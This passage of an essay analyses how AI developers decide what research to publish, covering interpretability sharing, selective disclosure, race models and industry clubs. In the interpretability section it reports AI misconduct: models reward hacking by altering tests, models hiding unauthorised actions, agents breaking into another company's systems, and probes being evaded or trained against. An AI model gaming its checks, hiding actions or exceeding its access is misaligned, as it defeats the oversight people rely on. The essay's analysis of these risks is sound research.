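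Researchers who keep their work secret get fewer corrections and attract fewer newcomers. One commenter quoted a writer who argued that interpretability tools improve through use, as programming libraries do when thousands of people report faults and add features. The writer would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if everyone could then look inside their models. Nate Soares, another researcher whom Hobbhahn and Chan consulted, thought that ideally a large community would share its findings internally and promise not to use them for capabilities. A commenter also favoured sharing within a "local cluster" but, when asked how it would work, could suggest little beyond keeping research within a single group.

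Hobbhahn and Chan recommend releasing risky work in stages. Researchers would first send it to a few trusted people. They might later post it on a specialist forum, then release it as a preprint, and finally present it at a conference. They would publish low-risk work widely from the start.

Sharing interpretability work only within a trusted circle may slow capability research, but it could also favour the companies that need the least help. Many of the best-known interpretability researchers work at frontier developers, so the circle is likely to include some of them. One employee in the circle is enough to give a large company early access, while a university with no one in it has to wait. One reply to Wache proposed giving certain findings to the leading laboratories' safety teams and a group of vetted outsiders. That might be the safest choice for a dangerous finding, but the laboratories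 would still get it before nearly everyone else.

### Using interpretability in training

Since 2023, researchers have used these tools to change models as well as study them. In August 2025, a team that included Anthropic researchers and fellows derived a "persona vector" for flattery by measuring how a model's activations differ when it flatters a user and when it doesn't. The team found that adding this vector while training on flawed data made the model less likely to learn to flatter. Because the vector already moved the activations toward flattery, training moved them less. The team removed the vector after training. They tested this on open models with seven and eight billion parameters, which are small enough for a university group to repeat the work.

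Other tools detect reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward by cheating. For example, a coding model might alter a test instead of fixing the program. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, reports in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) that an internal signal accompanies such cheating and that probes can detect it in real time.

A developer could use such a probe in training by giving no reward for any attempt it flags. If this worked, the model would cheat less and write more working programs, which customers will pay for. A company might then adopt the method even if it cared nothing about safety, as others did with RLHF.

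A model trained against a probe might learn to cheat in ways that the probe misses, which would leave the developer with a worse problem and a useless detector. Hobbhahn and Chan warned about this in 2023, and compared it to leaking exam questions. Publishing a trained probe would also help attackers, as with the fake-news detector Grover. In 2024, Luke Bailey and colleagues showed that someone with access to a probe for harmful requests could often reduce the share it caught from 100% to zero. Keeping the probe private offers less protection when the model's weights are public, because an attacker can train a similar probe and practise against it.

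### Who can use the most valuable tools

The largest interpretability teams have moved towards practical uses. Google DeepMind's team said in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to problems where it could measure progress. Anthropic's team had long aimed to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts, but it now puts more effort into work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026).

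One reason interpretability tools matter is that reading what a model writes may be becoming a less reliable way to catch bad behaviour. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another is that Anthropic needs to find out why its models have misbehaved, for example by attacking real computer systems and trying to hide actions they weren't allowed to take.

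Lindsey reports that fully explaining how a model works has proved difficult, but that translating activations into text is going well. Anthropic now runs monitors based on these translation tools on deployed models, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

This change could affect who benefits from publication. The induction-head paper explained something common to Transformers, so a group at Stanford could use it without access to Anthropic's models. A monitor fitted to Claude has no direct use for anyone else. Anthropic can still publish the method for building one, but it would be most useful to companies with powerful models of their own.

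Premise 4 is therefore quite plausible in this area, although access to a model's weights is scarcer than money. A bank that spends millions on Claude still can't read its activations, while a three-person start-up can read Kimi K3's if it can rent enough chips. The developers of closed models can also sell what they learn. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, notes that the law requires lenders to be able to explain some mortgage decisions, which rules out models that nobody can see inside. A developer that could explain its model's decisions well enough would gain those lenders as customers, and an outside expert without the weights couldn't offer the same service.

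The public still benefits if the monitors prevent accidents, but it has to take the developer's word that they work. When the two papers described by Lan and colleagues disagreed, researchers could work out why in a third study. If Anthropic reports that a monitor detected no problems in Claude, no outside team can repeat the check unless Anthropic gives it access. Henry notes that after an OpenAI research model's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, even OpenAI's own researchers could no longer query the model.

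Anthropic has announced one possible remedy in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. If that access includes activations, a small non-profit could run published tools on Claude without owning any chips, but only as long as Anthropic allowed it.

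## Why companies publish some results and withhold others

Anthropic has published the code for its natural language autoencoders but not the autoencoders it trained on Claude. This is an example of selective disclosure, in which a company publishes some results, methods or tools and withholds others. In *Cui Bono?* (2013), the management scholars Oliver Alexy, Gerard George and Ammon Salter call it "selective revealing". By their definition, a company voluntarily reveals something it could have kept secret, competitors can see it, and nobody can take it back.

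Full openness would mean releasing the Claude autoencoders along with the research on them, and secrecy would mean releasing neither. A patent makes an invention public but lets the owner forbid others to use it. Companies can combine publication with patents, as Google did when it published the Transformer and patented parts of it. A leak spreads knowledge without the company's consent, as happened when Llama's weights were put online in 2023.

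Since companies lose value when rivals use their papers, one that publishes anyway presumably expects something in return.

### What a company gains by publishing

A company that wants outside help normally has to find a partner and negotiate a contract. Alexy and his co-authors argue that publishing works better when the company doesn't know who could help, when too many people would have to coordinate, or when the best candidates are unwilling. Anyone interested can use the published material, and those who do start working in a direction that suits the company.

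A company can publish either a problem or a solution to encourage outside research that it can use. In January 2018, OpenAI published a list of seven unsolved research problems that had come up in its work. Meta offered a solution when it released Llama. Habibi (2025) found in *Open Sourcing GPTs* that language model researchers became significantly more active after that release. Meta could then use whatever those researchers made public, though so could its rivals.

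Publishing also helps companies recruit. Many AI researchers come from universities, where careers depend on papers, and a job that forbids publishing can make the next job harder to get. Apple, long known for secrecy, announced in December 2016 that its AI researchers could publish. In a private email in January 2016, OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy for a while "for recruitment purposes", but that it would be fine not to share the science later. OpenAI released the email in 2024 during a dispute with Elon Musk. Recruitment becomes a weaker reason to publish if all the leading companies restrict publication together, because researchers who want to work on the strongest models then have no more open company to join.

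A company may publish a technical standard because the standard is worth little unless competitors use it too. In November 2024, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to other software. Every connector that outsiders build for it also works with Claude. OpenAI adopted the protocol a few months later, so Anthropic did not have to adapt its products to a rival's standard.

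A company may also give away one product to earn more from another. Suppose a hospital will pay up to $100,000 a year for an AI system that requires both a model and chips. If the model costs $40,000, the hospital has at most $60,000 left for chips. If the model is free, a chipmaker can charge up to $100,000. This gives Nvidia a good reason to release its Nemotron models. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made a similar case for Llama in July 2024. He wrote that selling access to models wasn't Meta's business, and that he didn't want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed system, as it depends on Apple's rules for phone apps.

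Publication can also stop a rival from getting a patent, because a patent requires an advance on what is publicly known. In *Defensive Publications in an R&D Race* (2006), the economist Talia Bar showed why this may appeal to a firm that is behind. Suppose a patent takes three research steps beyond public knowledge. The leader has completed two and the follower one, and either firm is equally likely to finish its next step first. The follower must finish two steps before the leader finishes one, so it has a 25% chance of winning.

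If the rival publishes its one step, the patent will take four steps in total. The leader then needs two more and the rival three, which raises the rival's chance of winning to about 31%. The leader learns nothing from the publication because it had already taken that step. But both firms must pay for a longer race, so publishing is worthwhile for the rival only if the prize is large enough.

This motive is probably weak in AI, where developers rely more on secrecy than on patents. When DeepSeek described multi-head latent attention in 2024, it made the method much harder for others to patent, but that needn't have been why it published. Patents on AI methods may not be worth much anyway. The AI ethicist Mohamed Abdalla says nobody has paid Google for its patents on the Transformer, according to 许 (2026) in the China Science Daily article *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*.

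Finally, publishing builds a company's reputation. A result that others can reproduce is harder to fake than a start-up's claim that its model is excellent. In September 2025, *Nature* published DeepSeek's peer-reviewed paper on its R1 model. Peer review was unusual for a large language model. Companies can still choose which results to submit, so a good paper is better evidence about the work it describes than about the company as a whole.

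### Two models of open releases

Economists have studied when these benefits are large enough for a company to release a model's weights. Habibi compared major language models by their scores on a common test and found that developers were 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to openly release a model that scored 10 points out of 100 higher than the best open model available. For-profit developers were also less likely to release models than other organisations, but the largest technology companies were about 20% more likely to do so than other for-profit developers.

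In Habibi's mathematical model, a company that has built a new language model can release it permanently or keep it private for another period. Keeping it private brings in money from customers immediately, while releasing it lets outsiders improve the technology, which makes the company's own applications more profitable later. A bigger lead over open models makes customers willing to pay more, so the company is more likely to keep the model private.

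The effect of size is less obvious. Suppose a language model has 100 possible applications and licensing it would earn its owner $10 million. If the owner releases the model instead, the developers of each outside application make an improvement worth $10,000 to each of the owner's applications.

| Applications the company owns | Outside applications | Value of outside improvements | Better choice |
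|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 | $4.75 million | Keep private |
| 50 | 50 | $25 million | Release |
| 95 | 5 | $4.75 million | Keep private |

The small company has too few applications to benefit from the improvements, and the large one gets too few improvements from outside. Medium-sized companies are therefore the most open, which is the inverted U that Habibi predicts. For simplicity, the example holds licence income constant. In reality, the company with 95 applications would have few outside customers to lose, so it would give up less licence income by being open.

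Habibi thinks that language models have so many uses that even the largest technology companies own only a modest share of the applications. If so, every company would be on the rising side of the curve, where bigger companies are more open. The finding about large technology companies supports that part of the curve. The falling side, where bigger companies are less open, is hard to test if no company is big enough to be on it.

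OpenAI's choices fit the prediction about quality quite well. It kept its strongest models closed but in August 2025 released gpt-oss, a weaker model, when people could already download good ones from DeepSeek and others. Google likewise releases smaller models and keeps its largest closed. DeepSeek's release of R1 fits less well, because R1 was well ahead of other open models at the time. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, so it may have needed sales less than other start-ups.

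Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, ask how much of the return arrives later. In their model, owners first choose how open to make each model, on a scale that runs up to 1 for fully open. Developers of applications then choose which model to build on. A developer's gain from a model rises or falls with

Aq + βO + γqO + αp,

where q is the model's quality, O is its openness and p is the cost of using it. A, β, γ and α are weights that Jamison and Yu estimate from data on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and from model documentation. β could be positive or negative, because an open model is easier to adapt but leaves the developer to maintain it. γ captures the possibility that openness matters more for better models.

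Jamison and Yu estimate that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half its immediate costs. If releasing a model costs the owner $10 million in lost sales and help to rivals, and brings in $4 million at once, the owner must expect at least $6 million in later benefits to break even. They think these later benefits come from the developers who use the model. Those developers mostly produce applications, adapted models and data on how people use them, rather than improving the model itself as outside contributors to Linux and other open-source software do. The owner can learn from this work when it trains its next model.

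That is plausible, but Jamison and Yu infer the size of the later benefits partly by assuming that owners choose the most profitable level of openness. If an owner released a model to attract researchers or please a government, or simply misjudged the market, their method could count this as an expected gain from outside developers. Their analysis also covers only developers that release open models, so it can't explain why Anthropic or OpenAI keep their best models closed.

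Rivals can also learn from the outside developers who improve a company's open model. If most of their improvements are public, the company gains an advantage only from those it can see sooner or use better than its rivals. Meta, for example, could build outside improvements into apps that billions of people already used.

### Company policies since 2023

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, was a turning point because it described a major model but omitted its size, hardware, training compute, data and training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons. The report did include exam results and a long account of the model's risks. It also showed that OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's final loss using training runs at least a thousand times smaller, but its chart expressed compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, which hid the actual amount.

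Google DeepMind later tightened its publication rules. The Financial Times reported in April 2025, citing current and former researchers, that the company was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and that researchers had to persuade several colleagues before publishing. One researcher said they couldn't imagine the company releasing the Transformer papers today. The company said its new policies would still let its teams publish and contribute to the wider research community.

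Delaying publication by six months can give a company a lead of more than six months, because rivals also need time to adopt a method once it is published. Other developers took four to 13 months to release models that used DeepSeek's published methods. A rival that needs six months to adopt a method would have it a year after the discovery instead of six months after. The delay harms a student working on a four-year thesis far less, unless the student spends those six months rediscovering the method.

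Meta widened access to its models, then became more cautious. It limited the first Llama to selected researchers, then released Llama 2 in July 2023 for almost anyone to use commercially. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask for a licence, so Meta could refuse its largest competitors while letting small firms build on its work. In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", citing the safety risks of much stronger AI. In April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark without releasing its weights, though it hoped to open later versions.

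Habibi's inverted U can't easily explain that change, because Meta's share of the world's applications hadn't changed much. But Meta was spending far more on chips and researchers, which made income from selling a model more attractive. Either growing danger or growing costs could have led to the decision.

OpenAI became more open about one kind of information in November 2026, when Pachocki published the company's pretraining record in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. OpenAI's figure is the logarithm of perplexity. Researchers calculate it by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next token, then averaging the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

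*OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the figure was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model. At 0.99, a model gives the correct token a typical probability of about 37%, and at 0.76, about 47%. Pachocki expects further important abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know which ones.

The chart shows results but not the methods behind them. Raschka called the release "rare transparency" but would have liked to see the scores plotted against training compute. Without that, readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from larger training runs.

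Competitors could still learn something about OpenAI's strategy. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards. This suggests that OpenAI's progress during those years came mostly from reinforcement learning and other later stages of training. A rival that had given up on better pretraining might now reconsider. The pattern may be less clear than it looks, since OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI risk, also worries that the shape of the curve comes from the way OpenAI measured it.

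OpenAI's stated aim was to support common safety limits. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki didn't say where the first limit should be. The proposal could also serve OpenAI's interest in setting standards, because the company that suggests a measure can choose one that suits it. As Kaplan points out, a limit on pretraining loss would not restrict reinforcement learning, so it would favour developers that are good at that kind of training. There is no evidence that OpenAI chose the measure for that reason.

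Each developer tests its models on its own data, so OpenAI's scores can't be compared directly with Anthropic's or Google's. This is a serious weakness if the scores are used to set a common limit for all developers, but it also makes them safer to publish, because rivals can't use them to rank themselves precisely.

OpenAI's release also put pressure on other companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said it had shared more than Anthropic had, and Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to publish their scores. Kaplan wrote that developers rarely share such data and that he was "responding in kind". Alexy and his co-authors had considered when competitors respond to a disclosure with one of their own. In this case Anthropic had little to lose by doing so, since OpenAI had gone first and Anthropic had no lead in openness to protect.

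### Companies that publish no papers

Many AI companies have never published a scientific paper, or at least not one they led. In July 2026, John Ioannidis of Stanford University, who studies how science works, and his colleagues posted a preprint on AI "unicorns", private companies valued at more than $1 billion. 许 reports that they looked for papers and preprints from 317 such companies that existed at some point between 1998 and 2025. They counted only those with a company researcher as first or corresponding author, because either role shows that the company did a substantial part of the work.

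The unicorns had published 2,077 papers that met the criteria, including 1,389 peer-reviewed papers and 688 preprints. The average was 6.6 per company, but more than half had none. The top 5% of companies received over 90% of the citations, and OpenAI alone received nearly 40%. Even at OpenAI, which had about 4,500 employees, only eight people had published five or more such papers. In 2025, the unicorns produced about one in 1,000 AI papers.

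In a report reposted by Roughly Daily, Ioannidis called this "a very weird paradox" for a field with such scientific ambitions. In 2015 he was among the first to point out that Theranos, a blood-testing start-up that later turned out to have misrepresented its technology, had published no peer-reviewed research. The comparison is unfair to many AI companies, because customers can try a chatbot more easily than they can check a blood test. It better fits claims about safety or energy use, which outsiders often can't check.

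Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face objects that AI companies increasingly publish through blog posts and technical reports, often with code or data, because peer review can take months or years. The study didn't track these posts and reports, so its count would miss much of what the industry makes public, including OpenAI's loss record. Ghosh thinks where a company publishes matters less than whether it releases enough for others to check the work and build on it.

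The count also doesn't show how much research companies are withholding. A unicorn that sells a legal assistant built on another company's model may have done no research worth publishing. The count covers only private companies, so it leaves out Google and Meta, which have published many of the field's most important papers. The study is better evidence that few start-ups do research in the traditional academic way than that they are secretive.

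Nur Ahmed, who studies AI at the University of Arkansas, says AI companies publish few papers because they often gain little by revealing a technical advance. A drug company, by contrast, can publish a discovery and still protect it with a patent. Teece's term for the AI companies' position is weak appropriability, and it makes secrecy attractive even to companies with no safety concerns.

### Telling safety reasons from commercial ones

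When OpenAI released GPT-4, it cited both competition and safety as reasons for withholding details about the model. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that week that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition, though he expected that to change. Companies are rarely this frank. Outsiders normally have to infer a company's motives from what it does, which is hard because competition and safety often lead to the same choice.

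Habibi found that developers keep their better models closed, a pattern that would look much the same if every developer cared only about profit or only about safety. A model far ahead of anything people can download would earn more if its owner kept it private, and releasing it would give criminals capabilities they don't already have. A model that is no better than existing open ones is worth little to customers and adds little danger.

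In Habibi's model, a company that is far ahead may also benefit from making open-source development less efficient. It could do this by supporting rules against open releases, and he notes that large technology companies have called for such rules. Such a company might sincerely believe that open models are dangerous, but that belief would also suit its commercial interests.

The cases worth looking at are those where safety and profit point in different directions.

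| Information | Commercial interest | Safety interest | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to train GPT-4 | Withhold | Probably withhold | OpenAI withheld it |
| How to attack widely used cryptography | Weak either way | Withhold | OpenAI and Anthropic withheld it |
| Record of pretraining loss | Withhold | Publish | OpenAI published it, then Anthropic |
| Evidence that a company's model is less safe than a rival's | Withhold | Publish | Google DeepMind blocked a paper of this kind, according to an employee |

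The first case is consistent with more than one motive. The second supports the stated safety reason fairly well, because neither company sells attacks on cryptography and publishing the methods would have brought their researchers great prestige. The companies had consulted the US government about disclosure, so the decision wasn't entirely their own.

OpenAI's loss record is also evidence of a safety motive, because the company gave away some information about its position by publishing it. But the record showed rapid improvement, which could impress investors and recruits. Continuing to publish through a bad year would be stronger evidence of a safety motive, because this kind of disclosure is much harder for a company whose progress has stalled.

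In the last case, from the same Financial Times report, an employee said that Google DeepMind had blocked a paper showing that its Gemini model was less capable or less safe than rivals, especially GPT-4. If that is right, the company withheld a safety finding for a commercial reason. But this is one person's account, and the paper may have had other faults. The same employee said the company had blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because it might look like an attack on a competitor. A person close to the company denied that it blocks papers on security flaws, and said it routinely publishes them after warning the developers affected.

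The motives for withholding a method can also become easier to tell apart over time, because publishing it becomes less dangerous once better models are available to everyone. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November 2019, nine months after announcing it, having found no strong evidence of misuse. By contrast, OpenAI still hadn't published GPT-4's size or training data when it removed the model from ChatGPT in April 2025, even though anyone could download stronger models by then.

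Safety is a poor explanation for why OpenAI kept those details secret so long. Competition may explain it if the company still used some of the same methods in newer models. OpenAI may also have withheld its training data sources because newspapers and authors were suing it for using their work without permission, and a full list could have helped them in court.

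## How disclosure rules change competition between developers

A company decides what to publish in its own interest, but the decision also changes how close competing developers are and how much they know about each other. Both affect how careful developers can be without falling behind.

### Why shared methods can tighten a race

When developers share algorithms, they differ mainly in hardware. Bostrom worried that more of them would then be near the front in the last stages of a race to build extremely capable AI, and that each would find it harder to be cautious about safety.

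Some safety work may be possible only once the rest of a system exists. If that work takes six months and the nearest rival is three months behind, a developer that stops to do it loses the lead, perhaps to someone less careful. If a safety measure makes the system slower or weaker, only a developer with a long lead can keep using it while looking for something better. Having more developers close to the lead also makes it more likely that one of them will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

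Bostrom accepted that openness lowers the chance that one small group will control advanced AI and keep its benefits. Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI. But if chips are plentiful and only one more idea is missing, publishing everything else could allow a very small group to find that idea and build advanced AI.

Bostrom also considered a compromise in which a developer is open at first but stops sharing when the stakes rise. This would avoid much of the danger of a close race. However, a promise to share gives little protection against monopoly if the company can withdraw it, as OpenAI's retreat from openness suggests.

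The argument about pausing assumes that a leader would use its lead for safety, but a company that is a year ahead could just as well spend the year winning customers. A wide gap can also be dangerous in itself. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models two states racing to use a risky technology. In its model, bitter rivals create more risk when the gap between them is large, and closing the gap raises the risk only when the rivals are less hostile.

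### A race in which teams choose their own safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the worry about close races into a simple mathematical model. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ. It chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is

c − s,

and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team minds losing as much as it minds a disaster.

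Suppose there are two teams, each considers a win by the other as bad as a disaster, and both know that one is ahead by 0.3. The team behind can raise its score by dropping all its precautions, so the leader can be sure of staying ahead only if its safety level is no higher than 0.3, which leaves at least a 70% chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.9, it could choose a safety level of 0.9, and the chance would be only 10%. Publishing a method that helps the second team more than the first shrinks the lead and so, as Bostrom argues, makes disaster more likely.

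Armstrong and colleagues then asked what happens when the teams know less. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams.

| Enmity and range of capability | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams don't know where they stand. Such a team has an even chance of winning without cutting corners, so cutting them would often endanger a race it was going to win anyway.

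In the first row, public knowledge of teams' capabilities is the most dangerous because the leading team cuts corners whenever it sees a rival close behind. When teams know only their own capability (private knowledge), only the weak ones take big risks, and a weak team wins only if the other is weak too. In the third row, where losing matters less, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge.

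In the first two rows, halving μ makes capabilities more alike and raises the risk under public knowledge from 42% to 67%. If three more teams then join the race, the risk rises to 83%. Publication could make capabilities more alike by spreading good methods, and could add teams by letting in developers who couldn't have found those methods alone.

These results depend on the assumptions that the team with the highest score always wins and that teams choose their safety level once, make no agreements, and can cause a disaster only by winning. Complete ignorance seems unlikely in companies that test their models every day, although Armstrong and colleagues point out that a team may know its resources without knowing how hard the remaining problems are.

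### When knowing more makes a race safer

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, added luck to the same model. If k is a team's capability minus its safety, team i beats team j with probability

e^(m·kᵢ) / (e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ)),

where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m measures how decisive a lead is. A team ahead by 0.3 wins about 65% of the time if m is 2 and 95% of the time if m is 10.

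When luck matters a lot, a team gains little by cutting corners. Public knowledge of capabilities then does more good than harm, because teams that find out they are far apart compete less. When small leads are decisive, more of the risk comes from teams that find out they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues use a parameter, m, for how decisive small leads are. In their main example, public knowledge is safer than each team knowing only its own capability when m is below about 6, and riskier when m is higher. It is still at least as safe for teams to know no one's capability, including their own, as to know only their own.

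Openness can calm a race or speed it up, and the researchers illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961, the United States had learned that it had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had only four. More openness might have calmed that race. But when the launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed the Americans that the Soviets were slightly ahead in space, the United States sped up. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, because the researchers chose them to fit.

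Nobody has measured m, the decisiveness of the race, for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low in new fields and high when a technology improves on an existing one. Training a larger version of a familiar model would then be a more decisive race than searching for a new learning method. If that is right, publishing capability results becomes more dangerous as the route to the next advance becomes clearer.

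The optimistic part of their result also depends on developers giving up when they learn they are far behind. In the race game described earlier, from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, volunteers who fell behind tended to take more risks instead. However, those risks endangered only the player who took them, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone.

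Developers can also use information about each other to decide whether to slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep adjusting their speed while safety research advances steadily. Each would like to slow down if the other does too, so each needs to know whether the other has. The firms can hide a new model until they release it, and the longer it stays hidden, the more tempting it is to cheat by not slowing down.

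To illustrate how much the delay matters with invented figures, suppose each year of full-speed progress raises a firm's own profits at a rate of 30% and lowers its rival's at a rate of 20%. Suppose also that firms discount future profits at 15% a year, and that safety research can keep up if progress runs at half speed, but any faster progress brings a constant yearly risk of disaster.

- Below a risk of 5% a year, both firms race, however much they know.
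- Between 5% and 15%, they can both hold back if each finds out soon enough when the other speeds up. At 6%, "soon enough" is about a year.
- Above 15%, they can both hold back however long the delay.

The one-off models leave out this reason to publish capability results. OpenAI's pretraining record, published in support of common limits, is an example. But transparency may not be enough without trust. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms that strongly doubt each other's good sense keep racing. With moderate trust, somewhat better monitoring can make things worse, because each firm can wait to see the other stop before stopping itself, and only much better monitoring fixes this.

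All these models of information assume that each developer's methods stay fixed. Rivals can learn where a company stands from a benchmark score or a disclosure like Pachocki's curve, but they can improve their own position by using a published training method, such as those in DeepSeek's papers. An argument for publishing one kind of information therefore doesn't justify publishing the other.

### One discovery under five rules

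Suppose company A spends $1 billion on a training run, company B spends $500 million, and a university group spends $1 million. They all start with the same methods. A then discovers a way to train models at half the cost. The new method also makes a model's internal activity easier to read, so a monitor catches 90% of the model's harmful actions instead of 60%.

The table compares A's effective training budget with the others' under complete secrecy and under five ways of disclosing the discovery.

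| What A does | Advantage over B | Advantage over the university | Who gets the better monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps it secret | 4-fold | 2,000-fold | A |
| Publishes everything | 2-fold | 1,000-fold | Everyone |
| Publishes only the monitoring work | 2.7- to 4-fold | About 1,300- to 2,000-fold | Everyone, if it works without the training method |
| Publishes after six months | 4-fold, then 2-fold | 2,000-fold, then 1,000-fold | A, then everyone |
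| Shares it with B in a club | 2-fold | 2,000-fold | A and B |
| Tells the government first | 4-fold | 2,000-fold | A and anyone the government brings in |

If algorithms in the field improve sixfold a year, a 2-fold advantage is a lead of about five months and a 4-fold advantage is a lead of about nine. Developer A could therefore stop for six months of safety work and stay ahead if it kept the method secret, but not if it published everything. Bostrom worried that openness would reduce the leader's time for safety work in this way.

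Full publication also has an immediate safety benefit. If B has millions of users, they get the better monitor as soon as B adopts it, and the university can check whether the monitor works. So the choice depends partly on whether the greater danger comes from models already in use or from the next one, and on whether A would pause before building that next model.

If the monitoring work can be fully separated from the training method, publishing only the monitoring work shares the safety benefit and preserves A's advantage. But the explanation of why the monitor works may help B guess the training method. If B works out enough to get 1.5 times as much from its budget, A's advantage falls to about 2.7-fold. The monitor may also work only on models trained the new way, which would make the safety paper useless to everyone else. A could call the whole discovery a capability advance and publish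 nothing, and outsiders couldn't tell whether withholding the monitoring work was necessary.

### Delay and staged release

A six-month delay lets Company A take its six-month pause before Company B gets the method, and the time B then needs to adopt it adds to A's lead. The university also has to wait for the method, even though it was never going to overtake A. Company A could reduce the harm by releasing the monitor first and the training method later, if the two can be separated.

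Companies also release models in stages. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It offered the model to about a dozen large partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to some 40 other organisations that maintain important software. In September, OpenAI similarly limited the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of its Astra model to trusted testers initially, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

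People without access to Mythos can still benefit from it. If Microsoft uses it to fix a flaw in Windows, a dentist with one computer gets the fix too. But a small software firm without access has to wait, while attackers may be getting closer to finding its flaws with other models. Restricted access also gives the chosen companies early experience of what the next generation of models can do. This favours organisations that were already large or important, though it isn't simply a way of shutting out rivals, since Google has access and competes with Anthropic.

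Anthropic did publish some of what Mythos found. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks from July. One seriously weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other works on a reduced version of AES, a cipher that protects much of the world's data. Neither affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), thought the timing could hardly be better. New cryptographic standards are being chosen now, and openly published attacks on the candidates help in selecting sound ones.

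### Sharing within a club

If A shares its discovery only with B, both of their monitors improve and B stays in the race, but the university falls further behind both. A club like this can therefore make competition closer among the leaders while making it harder for anyone else to join them. This combines the closer competition that Bostrom saw as a danger of openness with the concentration he hoped openness would reduce.

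The main club of this kind is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025, it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The founders describe it as a safety body, but information about threats can also have commercial value. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were using the forum to exchange information about Chinese companies' attempts to distil their models.

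Two members can also cooperate directly. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reported that in the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models for safety problems that their own tests might have missed. They then posted the results so outsiders could learn from them too. Each company had its models tested by a team with experience building similar ones, which a university couldn't easily offer.

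Competition law limits what a club may do. US and EU law both forbid rivals to agree to restrict competition, and an agreement to slow down could count as doing so. A 2021 European case suggests what is allowed. The European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. The Commission accepted some of the companies' technical cooperation, such as standardising the opening of the cleaning-fluid tank.

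By analogy, A and B could probably share a test for dangerous behaviour. Sharing the monitor also looks fairly safe legally, unless they agree not to build a better one. Sharing the half-price training method is riskier, particularly if they discuss what they will charge customers or when they will release their next models. An agreement to pause for six months would be riskier still, even if safety were the only motive. Legal doubts could therefore stop the coordination that makes shared information useful in the Fudenberg and Koh models. A government could remove these doubts with an exemption, but would then have to decide who can join and whether outsiders get the results.

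Membership could also come with conditions. *The IAEA Solution*, a model by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, considers a deal in which a technological leader shares some discoveries and the follower gives up one kind of technology in return. The name refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with peaceful nuclear technology and checks that they aren't building weapons. When winning is very valuable, such a deal can prevent a race only if the gap between the two is neither too large nor too small. In the invented case, A might offer the monitor and the training method if B agreed not to build an especially dangerous system. B would have little to gain from the offer if it were almost level with A, and A would have little reason to make it if B were too far behind to catch up.

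### Telling governments first

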